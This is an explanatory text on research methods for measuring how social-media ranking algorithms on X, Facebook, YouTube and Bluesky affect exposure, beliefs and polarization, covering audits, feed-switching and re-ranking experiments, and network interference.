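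This design compares someone using YouTube normally with someone who lets the recommender decide everything. It doesn't show what the person would watch if YouTube had no recommendations. If a user always picks the most partisan of twenty suggestions, the method attributes the result to the user, although the recommender suggested those videos.

### Comparing one account's two feeds

X, formerly Twitter, offers a ranked For You feed and a Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. An auditor can open both on the same account, so differences between users can't explain a gap between the feeds. The *amplification ratio*, which Huszár and colleagues introduced in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), expresses the gap as a percentage:

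amplification = (share of posts in the ranked feed ÷ share in the chronological feed − 1) × 100%.

For Ian, this is 13 ÷ 10 − 1, or 30%. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the ratio measures the whole effect of switching feeds, including the effect of these posts.

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two feeds during the American midterm elections of November 2022. Its 20 automated accounts each started by following one Senate candidate, then followed more accounts over several weeks. Half added random accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted, and the other half added accounts from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. The automated accounts never liked, posted or replied. Eighteen of them produced complete data, totaling 90,544 tweets.

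The study scored each tweet's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right), based on whom the author retweeted. The ranked feed shifted the average score to the right by 0.12, far less than the 1.54 difference between accounts with right-leaning and left-leaning networks. The ranked feed had a clearer effect on rumours. Accounts with right-leaning networks saw at least one false or unsupported election story in 28% of sessions on the ranked feed, compared with 14% on the chronological feed.

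For accounts with left-leaning networks, links to unreliable websites appeared in a smaller share of tweets on the ranked feed than on the chronological feed (0.1% versus 0.7%). But they made up a larger share of all links on the ranked feed (9.0% versus 3.8%), because it showed far fewer links of any kind.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed scripts with a language model in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas with different demographics and politics, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. For 24 days from election day in November 2024, GPT-4o read each post in character and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account had four sessions a day on each feed.

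| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification in For You feed | 95% confidence interval | Change per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% | +5.4 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% | +3.5 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% | −0.4 |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% | +1.5 |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% | +4.5 |

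Toxic posts have the largest ratio but add only 1.5 posts per hundred, because they are rare to begin with. The averages also hide differences between personas. The ranked feed amplified toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning personas but had no clear effect on them for right-leaning personas. It amplified right-leaning posts by more than 20% for both groups, which is hard to explain if the algorithm is showing people posts they agree with.

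Within each persona, Morosini and colleagues also randomly varied the age, gender or location that X could infer from the profile. The personas' instructions stayed the same, so the comparison isolates X's response to the profile. None of the average effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Of 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. X therefore appears to respond to these signals differently for different kinds of user, although any single one of the 26 results could be due to chance.

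### Real users' feeds on X

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to compare the For You and Following feeds of 715 real American users in September and October 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), these users also took a survey that scored them on 19 values, such as humility and hedonism. *Whose Values* (2025) used the same kind of extension with 281 users and collected an average of 207 posts from each For You feed and 776 from each Following feed.

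The accounts people followed mostly posted things that matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with them. In an article carried by Stuff, members of the research team attribute this to replies. People often reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm appeared to learn much more from a reply than from a like. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The promoted content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The team thinks this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to, but Epstein told 404 Media that X might also carry more right-wing content.

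The study was observational, so the link between replies and feeds could exist partly because feeds affect replies. Someone whose feed is full of objectionable posts has more chances to reply to them.

X had not formally responded when Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* covered the study in August 2026. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that angry replies had been causing people to see more "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger. Bier said that X had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His account supports the team's explanation for 2024. A new audit could check whether the change worked as well as he says.

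The replies also show why exposure is a poor guide to belief. These users saw more of certain posts because they had argued with them, and the posts may have hardened their opposition. Automated accounts can't be used to test for this effect, because they have no beliefs to change. The personas in the audit by Morosini and colleagues kept the same instructions for all 24 days, whatever they read, so that audit leaves out how a feed and its reader's beliefs change each other.

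### Why audits reach different conclusions

Duskin and colleagues conclude that a user's network matters more than the algorithm, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing on YouTube mostly reflects users' preferences. The audits of TikTok and X, however, found a marked tilt. The findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 10% of a left-leaning user's chronological feed and 50% of a right-leaning user's, and the ranked feed raises these shares to 12% and 60%. Most of the difference between the two users comes from who they follow, but the algorithm has also increased the share of right-leaning posts by a relative 20% for both. A researcher could truthfully report either that users' choices matter more than the algorithm or that the platform favours the right.

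The second finding may matter more for effects across a population than its size suggests. A tilt that is the same for everyone shifts the average feed, while people's own choices pull their feeds in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

Platforms also leave users different amounts of choice. YouTube users usually pick the next video from a list, while TikTok users can influence what comes next only indirectly, for example by liking a video. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, an article by the TikTok audit team, argues that this makes any systematic pattern easier to see. It also reports that the team's earlier audit of YouTube found a left-leaning skew, so the direction of the skew isn't the same on every platform.

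What the accounts do also matters. The accounts in the 2022 audit never engaged with a post, so they couldn't have set off the cycle of angry replies that Epstein and colleagues describe. The AI agents couldn't write replies either, yet X still showed the left-leaning ones many more toxic posts. So replies may not be the whole explanation, although the agents could open a post's replies, which might send X a similar signal. The agents' instructions also pushed them to act on at least one post in five, which may have given X more to learn from than a typical user would.

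Finally, the audits studied different systems. The 2022 data predate major changes that followed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, and X changed its ranking again in 2026.

### When past influence counts as choice

The most serious objection to comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one is that the platform may have influenced which accounts appear in the chronological feed. In an experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that the algorithm leads users to follow accounts that they may keep following after it is turned off.

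Suppose that, left to himself, Ian would have followed accounts with 4 anti-vaccine posts in every hundred. Over the years, the platform's suggestions raised this to 10, and today's ranked feed shows him 13. Compared with a platform that had never suggested or ranked anything, the algorithm has added 9 posts, an increase of 225%. An audit would attribute only 3 of those posts to the algorithm, an amplification of 30%, and the other 6 to Ian's preference.

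New automated accounts don't necessarily avoid this problem. The AI agents chose the first accounts they followed from X's suggestions, and right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by more than two to one in their Following feeds. The mix of personas or the election result may explain some of that imbalance, but X's suggestions may explain some too, and the amplification ratio uses these imbalanced feeds as its baseline. In the 2022 audit, no person chose the networks, and half the accounts followed only Twitter's suggestions. The figure of 1.54 therefore measures the effect of whom an account follows, whether the user or the platform picked them.

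Past suggestions could also have made a user's Following feed more politically varied. Duskin and colleagues cite their own earlier audit, in which following "Who to Follow" suggestions built less politically uniform networks than following accounts that friends had retweeted. If suggestions have had this effect, an audit that treats the Following feed as pure choice will miss a moderating effect of the platform, so auditors can't correct for past suggestions just by assuming that the true effect is larger.

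Counterfactual bots have the same weakness, because the histories they copy include videos that YouTube recommended. The TikTok accounts started with no such history, but their preferences came from a single day of viewing that researchers chose, so they can't show how years of recommendations affect a person's taste.

A platform could reduce the problem by recording how each follow began. An auditor could then rebuild the chronological feed without the accounts that users found through suggestions or the ranked feed. The result would still be approximate, since Ian might have found some of the removed accounts anyway, and might have found some of the remaining ones through a friend the platform had suggested.

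## Experiments that switch or re-rank a feed

An audit can measure how a ranked feed differs from a chronological one. To find out whether the difference changes anyone's mind, researchers have to vary the feed and then ask people what they believe. Assigning feeds at random keeps people's earlier tastes from affecting which feed they get.

In the earlier example of two groups of 500 users, with 60% believers in one and 20% in the other, belief was 24 points higher among exposed users because of how the ranker selected them, although the content had no effect. Suppose the platform instead flips a coin to decide whether each user sees the content. About 250 people from each group see it, and about 200 of those 500 are believers (150 + 50). The 500 people who don't see it also include about 200 believers, so the gap disappears.

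In the causal graph, the coin flip removes the arrow from past clicks to exposure. E[Y(0) | A = 1] then equals E[Y(0) | A = 0], apart from small chance differences between the groups, so the observed gap estimates the effect. Unlike matching, the coin flip also balances the groups on traits that nobody has recorded or thought of. In this example, chance would typically move the gap about 3 points away from zero, and less in a larger sample.

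Random assignment prevents confounding only when researchers compare the assigned groups. People assigned to a ranked feed still shape it with their clicks, so comparing those who saw many anti-vaccine posts with those who saw few would again be confounded by taste. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, add that a control group is never fully isolated, because what treated users do influences its members.

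### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Facebook ran the best-known early experiment of this kind on 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published it in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. When some users opened their News Feed, Facebook left out 10% to 90% of their friends' posts that contained positive words, depending on the user. For others, it did the same with posts that contained negative words. Control groups lost posts at random, which let the researchers separate the effect of removing emotional posts from the effect of shortening the feed.

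Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand in their own posts. Those who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive words per thousand. The largest effect was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations (SD).

The experiment is good evidence that changing a feed can change what people write, but weaker evidence about how they feel, since someone whose friends all sound gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. It did not measure beliefs. Facebook hadn't told the users about the experiment, and after a public outcry the journal published a statement of editorial concern. The participants in the later experiments on Meta's platforms and on X had agreed to take part.

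### The 2020 election study

In 2020 Meta worked with outside academics on a set of experiments around the American presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the one that switched off the ranking algorithm. It included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked feed.

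The change had large effects on what people saw. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but almost half as much uncivil content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences made up the difference.

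The study found no significant effect after three months on affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other), issue polarization, political knowledge or turnout.

This may mean that the feed's order matters little for political attitudes. One possible reason, according to Iyer, is that posts linking to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook. Alternatively, the effects of different changes to the feed may have cancelled out. If untrustworthy and uncivil posts both make people more hostile, a feed with more untrustworthy posts and fewer uncivil ones could leave hostility unchanged.

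People also spent much less time on the platforms when the feed was chronological. Iyer reports that they moved some of that time to other platforms, spending 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. The experiment compared ordinary use of a ranked feed with lighter use of a chronological feed and more exposure to other companies' recommendations. That comparison is useful to a regulator who wants to know what a chronological default would do, but it doesn't show how the order of posts affects someone who reads the same number of them.

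Two companion experiments changed other parts of the Facebook feed. One removed all reshared posts, and the other reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither detected an effect on polarization. In a further experiment, researchers paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election, which allowed a comparison between using the platform and not using it. The experiment enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Those who left Facebook reported somewhat less support for Donald Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

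### When the comparison feed changes

During the experiment, Facebook changed the ranked feed that served as the comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) note that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate Meta dataset, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% while these changes were probably in effect.

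Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 such posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked figure by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, and the gap between the feeds would be roughly half as large.

This correction is rough because Bagchi and colleagues classify sources differently from the original study, and the fall they measured began on 3 November, 40 days into a 91-day experiment. They also note that a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the fall.

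Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used" as the alternative to Facebook's algorithm. That caveat doesn't cover a change to Facebook's algorithm itself halfway through the experiment. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later contribution to the dispute, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

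The criticism is strongest against the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally reduces misinformation. It applies less directly to the null results for attitudes, because random assignment still made the two groups comparable. But the chronological feed was compared with a feed that Meta was trying to make calmer, and it might have looked better against the usual one.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

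Almost everyone in the Meta study started with a ranked feed, so the researchers could only test switching it off. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked For You feed and a chronological Following feed, and about a quarter had chosen Following. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used this split to test switching the ranked feed both on and off, without X's cooperation.

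The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people answered a second survey. About a fifth of those who started had dropped out, and the dropout rate was almost the same for both feeds.

In the second survey, 85% of respondents said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded the setting, the figure was 89%. If 85% of each group complied and everyone else used the other feed, the groups differed by about 71 percentage points in their use of the ranked feed. Dividing the main effect below by 0.71 (the Wald ratio) raises it from 0.12 to about 0.17 SD. Gauthier and colleagues describe their own estimates for compliers as very similar to the intention-to-treat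 effects.

The table gives the results for three political questions, before any statistical adjustment.

| | Chose chronological, stayed | Chose chronological, switched to ranked | Chose ranked, stayed | Chose ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Share of top policy priorities that Republicans also favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
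| Consider the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Do not view President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

(Slightly fewer people answered the question about Zelensky.)

Switching the algorithm on moved all three answers in a conservative direction. An index combining every question about policy and current events shifted by 0.12 SD in the same direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, and Democrats' views barely changed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the index (the estimate was 0.02 SD in the conservative direction).

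People changed their views on particular questions, but neither switch affected their party identification or affective polarization (dislike of the other side).

The browser extension also recorded 100 posts from each of a participant's two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while those from news organizations were 58% less common. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed may therefore tilt to the right without anyone instructing it to favour a political side. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a commentator argues that a model trained to predict engagement will favour right-wing and populist accounts because their posts provoke so many reactions.

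### Whether the influence persists

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two switches to the accounts people follow while the algorithm is on. Users who switched to the ranked feed became 0.18 SD more likely to follow conservative activists. Following an account also puts its posts in the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. There had been no such difference at the start. People who had used the ranked feed for years would already have followed such accounts, and they didn't unfollow them when the algorithm went off.

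If this is right, the Meta study's null result provides little evidence about whether Facebook's algorithm had influenced people before 2020. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* similarly warns that the Meta experiments don't show that social media never created polarization.

The experiment, however, measured the two effects in different people. The "on" effect comes from people who had chosen the chronological feed, and the "off" effect from people who had kept the ranked one. Suppose that the ranked feed influences only the first group, whose views revert as soon as it goes away, and that it has never affected the second group. Switching it on would then shift the first group's attitudes by 0.12 SD, and switching it off would not change the second group's. These results would match what Gauthier and colleagues found,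 even though no influence persists in this scenario.

The asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to about 0.14 SD, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.05. But the asymmetry could still arise because the two switches were tested on different kinds of people.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this possibility. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, more educated and more likely to be white, and they used X more for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, and the effects didn't vary with how likely a person was, given those traits, to have chosen one feed or the other. These checks cover only recorded traits. Someone who seeks out the chronological setting may also want more control over what they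 read, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that such a trait could affect how people respond to the same posts. The problem of latent traits therefore remains in this randomized experiment, because people had chosen their starting feed before they were randomly assigned to one.

The levels in the table give some support to persistence. After seven weeks with the ranked feed, 40.9% of those who had switched to it lacked a positive view of Zelensky, almost the same as the 41.0% among people who had been using it all along. The other two rows show a similar convergence. We would expect this if the algorithm had already moved the long-term users by about as much. If it had never affected them, the match would be a coincidence. But the comparison is observational, and the two groups might have differed in their politics anyway.

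The evidence on follows suggests that exposure persists, since the newly followed accounts stay in the chronological feed. The experiment can't show whether a changed belief would survive without those accounts' posts. If follows fully explain the lasting effect, a platform could undo some of the influence by helping users unfollow accounts they found through the algorithm, but that wouldn't work if the beliefs last by themselves.

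A press summary, Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), overstates the evidence by describing the effects as shown to persist after users return to a chronological feed. Researchers could test persistence by taking people who had just spent seven weeks with the ranked feed, returning a random half of them to the chronological one and surveying everyone again later. They would need roughly 600 people in each half to detect the loss of a 0.12 SD shift about as reliably as the original experiment detected the shift. The total would be about twice the 580 people who switched the algorithm on in 2023.

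Those small groups also leave the size of the "on" effect uncertain. The interval runs from 0.04, a shift that few people would notice, to 0.21, which is about five times as large. The evidence on account follows is even more limited, because only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names.

Four researchers commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). All four praised the design, but they differed on persistence. Celia Díaz Catalán, a political scientist and sociologist in Madrid, thought the experiment had captured persistence, though she considered it unknown whether the effect lasts in the long term. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, gave a reading that fits the design better. She called persistence a hypothesis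 and noted that unobserved traits could influence both the initial choice of feed and the response to treatment.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, argued that the algorithm works by amplifying engaging content, which in this setting happened to be conservative, and not by direct ideological persuasion. Participants' attitudes shifted either way, but the distinction matters for predicting what would happen elsewhere. In a country where the most engaging posts come from the left, the same algorithm might push opinion to the left. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, also warned against applying the result to other platforms, and pointed out that a seven-week experiment can't show the effect of years of exposure.

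### Moving one kind of post

Switching between feeds changes many things at once. On X in 2023, it changed how many activists, news reports, entertainers and strangers appeared in the feed, and the order of the posts. Opposing effects could cancel out and produce a null result, and a positive result doesn't show which posts caused the effect.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked only polarizing posts. A browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed on X and rearranged it before it reached the screen. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that showed at least four counted as polarizing,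 and they made up 10.6% of the average feed.

The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three days served as a baseline. It had two parts, each with its own control group:

- In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved polarizing posts far down the feed. Treated participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group.
- In the second, with 529 people, the extension inserted extra polarizing posts that matched the participant's own politics. Treated participants saw 23% more.

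Afterwards, people rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer polarizing posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.1. Seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results and also showed changes in anger and sadness, but those changes had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

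The two effects are about the same size, even though the first treatment removed roughly ten posts per hundred and the second added only two or three. Adding hostility may affect readers more than removing it, or the added posts may have had an unusually strong effect because they agreed with the reader. The intervals are also wide enough that the similarity could be due to chance.

Piccardi and colleagues started from X's own ranking and tested the effect of making hostile posts rarer or more common in it. Gauthier and colleagues compared the whole ranking with a chronological feed. The first experiment helps a platform decide whether to demote hostile posts. It can't show how much hostility the platform's algorithm has caused, because that also depends on how many more hostile posts people see with the algorithm than without it.

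An audit by Morosini and colleagues found that X's ranked feed contained 4.5 more polarizing posts per hundred than the Following feed. If removing about ten such posts per hundred makes people 2.1 degrees warmer, and the effect is proportional, the extra 4.5 would make them about one degree colder. This estimate is very rough because the two studies define "polarizing" differently, the audit used AI agents instead of people, and the calculation leaves out everything else that the algorithm changes.

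The outcomes differ too. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party, not views on policy, and one can change without the other. Participants in the X experiment, for example, changed their minds about current events without becoming more hostile.

### Longer and broader re-ranking experiments

Ten days is short, and people may get used to a new feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a similar experiment for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension re-ranked Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people, except for a control group of 2,729 who kept the platforms' own ranking. The others got one of five algorithms, three of which the team had chosen through a competition among researchers.

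| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Moved up posts showing traits such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
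| Add news | Inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the 0-to-100 scale. They became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own.

The evidence for this small effect is not strong. Stray and colleagues had specified ten main outcomes in advance, and the fall in polarization was significant only at the 5% level. If the ten outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 40%. But they had planned to pool the five algorithms, all five estimates were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had also found a change in that direction. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence,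 empathy with the other party or knowledge of the news, even among people who had extra news in their feeds.

More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. The team found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which is the main worry. The participants who stayed may still respond differently from those who left.

The measured effect is probably too small, for two reasons. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary feed on their phones. The team also assigned people to conditions individually, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

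Both this study and Piccardi and colleagues' compare their effects with the long-term rise in American polarization, which Stray and colleagues put at about 0.6 degrees a year. On that basis, the feeds reduced polarization by as much as it rises in two and a half to three years. The comparison conveys the size of the effects, but it doesn't mean that feeds caused the rise or that another six months would reduce polarization by as much again.

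These results conflict less than they seem to with the null result for polarization in the X experiment. Gauthier and colleagues' published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03 SD for the effect of switching the algorithm on. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.027 SD, although its index isn't quite the same measure because it also includes party identification.

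Participants who were given the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly with the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds more per day on X.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues, presented at a 2026 conference, in which simple changes to how an algorithm selected content affected the beliefs people formed.

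*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) studied what people believe about one another. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University assigned 2,000 American partisans on the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, as the large platforms do, another was chronological, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to Northwestern University (2026), the engagement-based feed amplified hostile and moralizing political content, and the third feed reduced this without making people enjoy Bluesky less.

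The team argues that engagement ranking misleads users about how other people talk about politics, making partisan hostility seem more common than it is. A feed could do this without persuading anyone of any political claim. If 5% of users are extreme but write 30% of the posts that someone sees, that person may reasonably conclude that extremism is widespread.

Because the researchers wrote all three algorithms, no company could quietly change the comparison feed as Facebook did in 2020. But their engagement-based feed only imitates the large platforms' feeds, so its effects may differ from those of X's or Facebook's ranking.

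## When treated users affect untreated users

The feed experiments used the control group to estimate what would have happened without the new feed. That estimate goes wrong if the two groups talk to each other. Suppose Joey gets a feed with fewer anti-vaccine posts, becomes less distrustful of the vaccine and tells Ian, who is in the control group, that it is fine. Ian's distrust then falls too, so the gap between them understates the feed's effect. This is called *interference*, which means that one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

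With interference, Ian has more than two potential outcomes, because his belief depends on other people's feeds as well as his own. The *direct effect* is the effect of his own feed on him, with his contacts' feeds held fixed. The *indirect effect* is the effect of his contacts' feeds on him. The *total effect* compares a world in which everyone gets the new feed with one in which nobody does. A regulator writing a rule for a whole platform needs the total effect.

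Suppose a new feed shifts a person's belief by 0.03 SD, and having all of one's contacts on it adds another 0.04 SD, in proportion to the share who have it:

shift = 0.03 × (1 with the new feed, 0 without) + 0.04 × (share of contacts with the new feed).

If the platform flips a coin for each user, about half of everyone's contacts get the new feed. The treated group shifts by 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 SD and the control group by 0.02. The two arms differ by 0.03, while giving the feed to everyone would shift beliefs by 0.07. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 0.03 more precise. Giving the feed to just 1% of users would still produce a difference of 0.03, because the control group would barely move and nearly all of the treated users' contacts would have the old feed.

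### When the comparison overstates the effect

The indirect effect can also work against the direct one. Suppose the new feed raises people's distrust of vaccines by 0.03 SD, and they forward some of its posts to their contacts. The posts put the contacts off, which lowers their distrust by 0.02 SD if all their own contacts have the feed. The arms still differ by 0.03 SD, but the total effect is 0.01 SD. If the contacts' distrust fell by 0.04 SD instead, the total effect would be −0.01 SD and the experiment's estimate would have the wrong sign.

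Experiments on authors can give misleading results because authors compete for attention. If a platform moves the posts of half its campaigners up the feed, the other campaigners' posts move down. The promoted campaigners might gain 10% more readers and the rest lose 10%, even though promoting everyone equally would change nothing.

Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference in Connected Populations with Contagion*, separate two routes by which one person's treatment can affect another. In *spillover*, the treatment itself affects the other person, as when a teenager shares an advertisement with a friend. In contagion, the first person's changed outcome does so, as when the friend sees the teenager's new clothes and buys some too. They derive formulas for a population of two-person households. If everyone is connected to their housemate and there is only contagion,

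effect of a person's own treatment = β / (1 − δ²), and total effect = β / (1 − δ).

β is the effect before the housemates react to each other, and δ is the share of one person's change that passes to the other. The δ² appears because some of Ian's change passes to Joey and back to Ian. With β = 0.03 and δ = 0.5, the effect of a person's own treatment is 0.04 and the total effect is 0.06. If housemates react against each other, so that δ = −0.5, the effect of a person's own treatment is still 0.04, but the total effect is 0.02. An experiment that assigned each housemate separately would measure 0.04 in both cases.

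Bhadra and Schweinberger also prove that, in a broad class of large networks, contagion can raise or lower the total effect but can't cancel it or reverse its sign. Spillover can cancel or reverse the total effect, as in the example of the forwarded posts.

### The 61-million-person voting experiment

Researchers can measure an indirect effect by randomizing what one person sees and recording what that person's friends do. On 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message at the top of their News Feeds encouraging them to vote. The message had an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,044 users got the message without the pictures, and a control group of 613,096 got no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records in *A 61-million-person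 experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012).

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who got the message with friends' pictures than in the control group (standard error 0.17). The version without pictures had no detectable effect, although its standard error was 0.28.

Bond and colleagues then compared the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people who didn't. Facebook assigned the messages at random, so if a person is likelier to vote when a friend gets the message, homophily can't be the reason. Each close friend who got the message raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points, where "close" friends were the ten or so with whom a user interacted most on the site. When the researchers randomly reshuffled who got the message in simulations, 95% of the estimates fell between −0.181 and 0.174. Messages to a user's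 other 139 or so friends had no detectable effect on whether the user voted.

This is the effect of Joey receiving the message, not the effect of his voting. Joey might have stayed home but mentioned the election to Ian over lunch. Bond and colleagues think face-to-face conversations probably explain some of the influence they measured.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. This time phone notifications prompted some treated users to log in, so comparing only people who logged in would no longer have been a randomised comparison. The researchers instead analysed all 15 million users they could match to voting records. Turnout was 0.17 percentage points higher among treated users, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.05 to 0.40). After adjusting for whether people had voted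 in 2010, the difference was 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44).

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout, in percentage points | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect of each close friend who got the message | 0.224 | 0.10 |
| Close friends per user | about 10 | about 5 |
| Estimated extra votes, direct | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated extra votes, through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

(The 2012 study used a stricter definition of a close friend.)

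Several researchers worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent replication. It is still good evidence that the message affected people who never received it, because the effect per close friend again fell outside the range that chance would usually produce.

### How small effects add up

The vote totals are less certain than the existence of an indirect effect. For 2012, Jones and colleagues multiplied the direct effect (0.0024) by the 14.5 million treated users they had matched, then divided by 0.40 because their records covered about 40% of registered voters. For the indirect effect, they multiplied 0.001 per close friend by five friends and scaled the result up the same way. They assumed the message had no effect on users they couldn't match, which probably makes the totals too low.

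Multiplying a small estimate by millions of people also multiplies its error. If the spread of the simulated estimates in 2010 approximates the error in the real one, the 95% interval runs from roughly 60,000 to 500,000 for votes gained through close friends, and from about 9,000 to 110,000 for direct votes.

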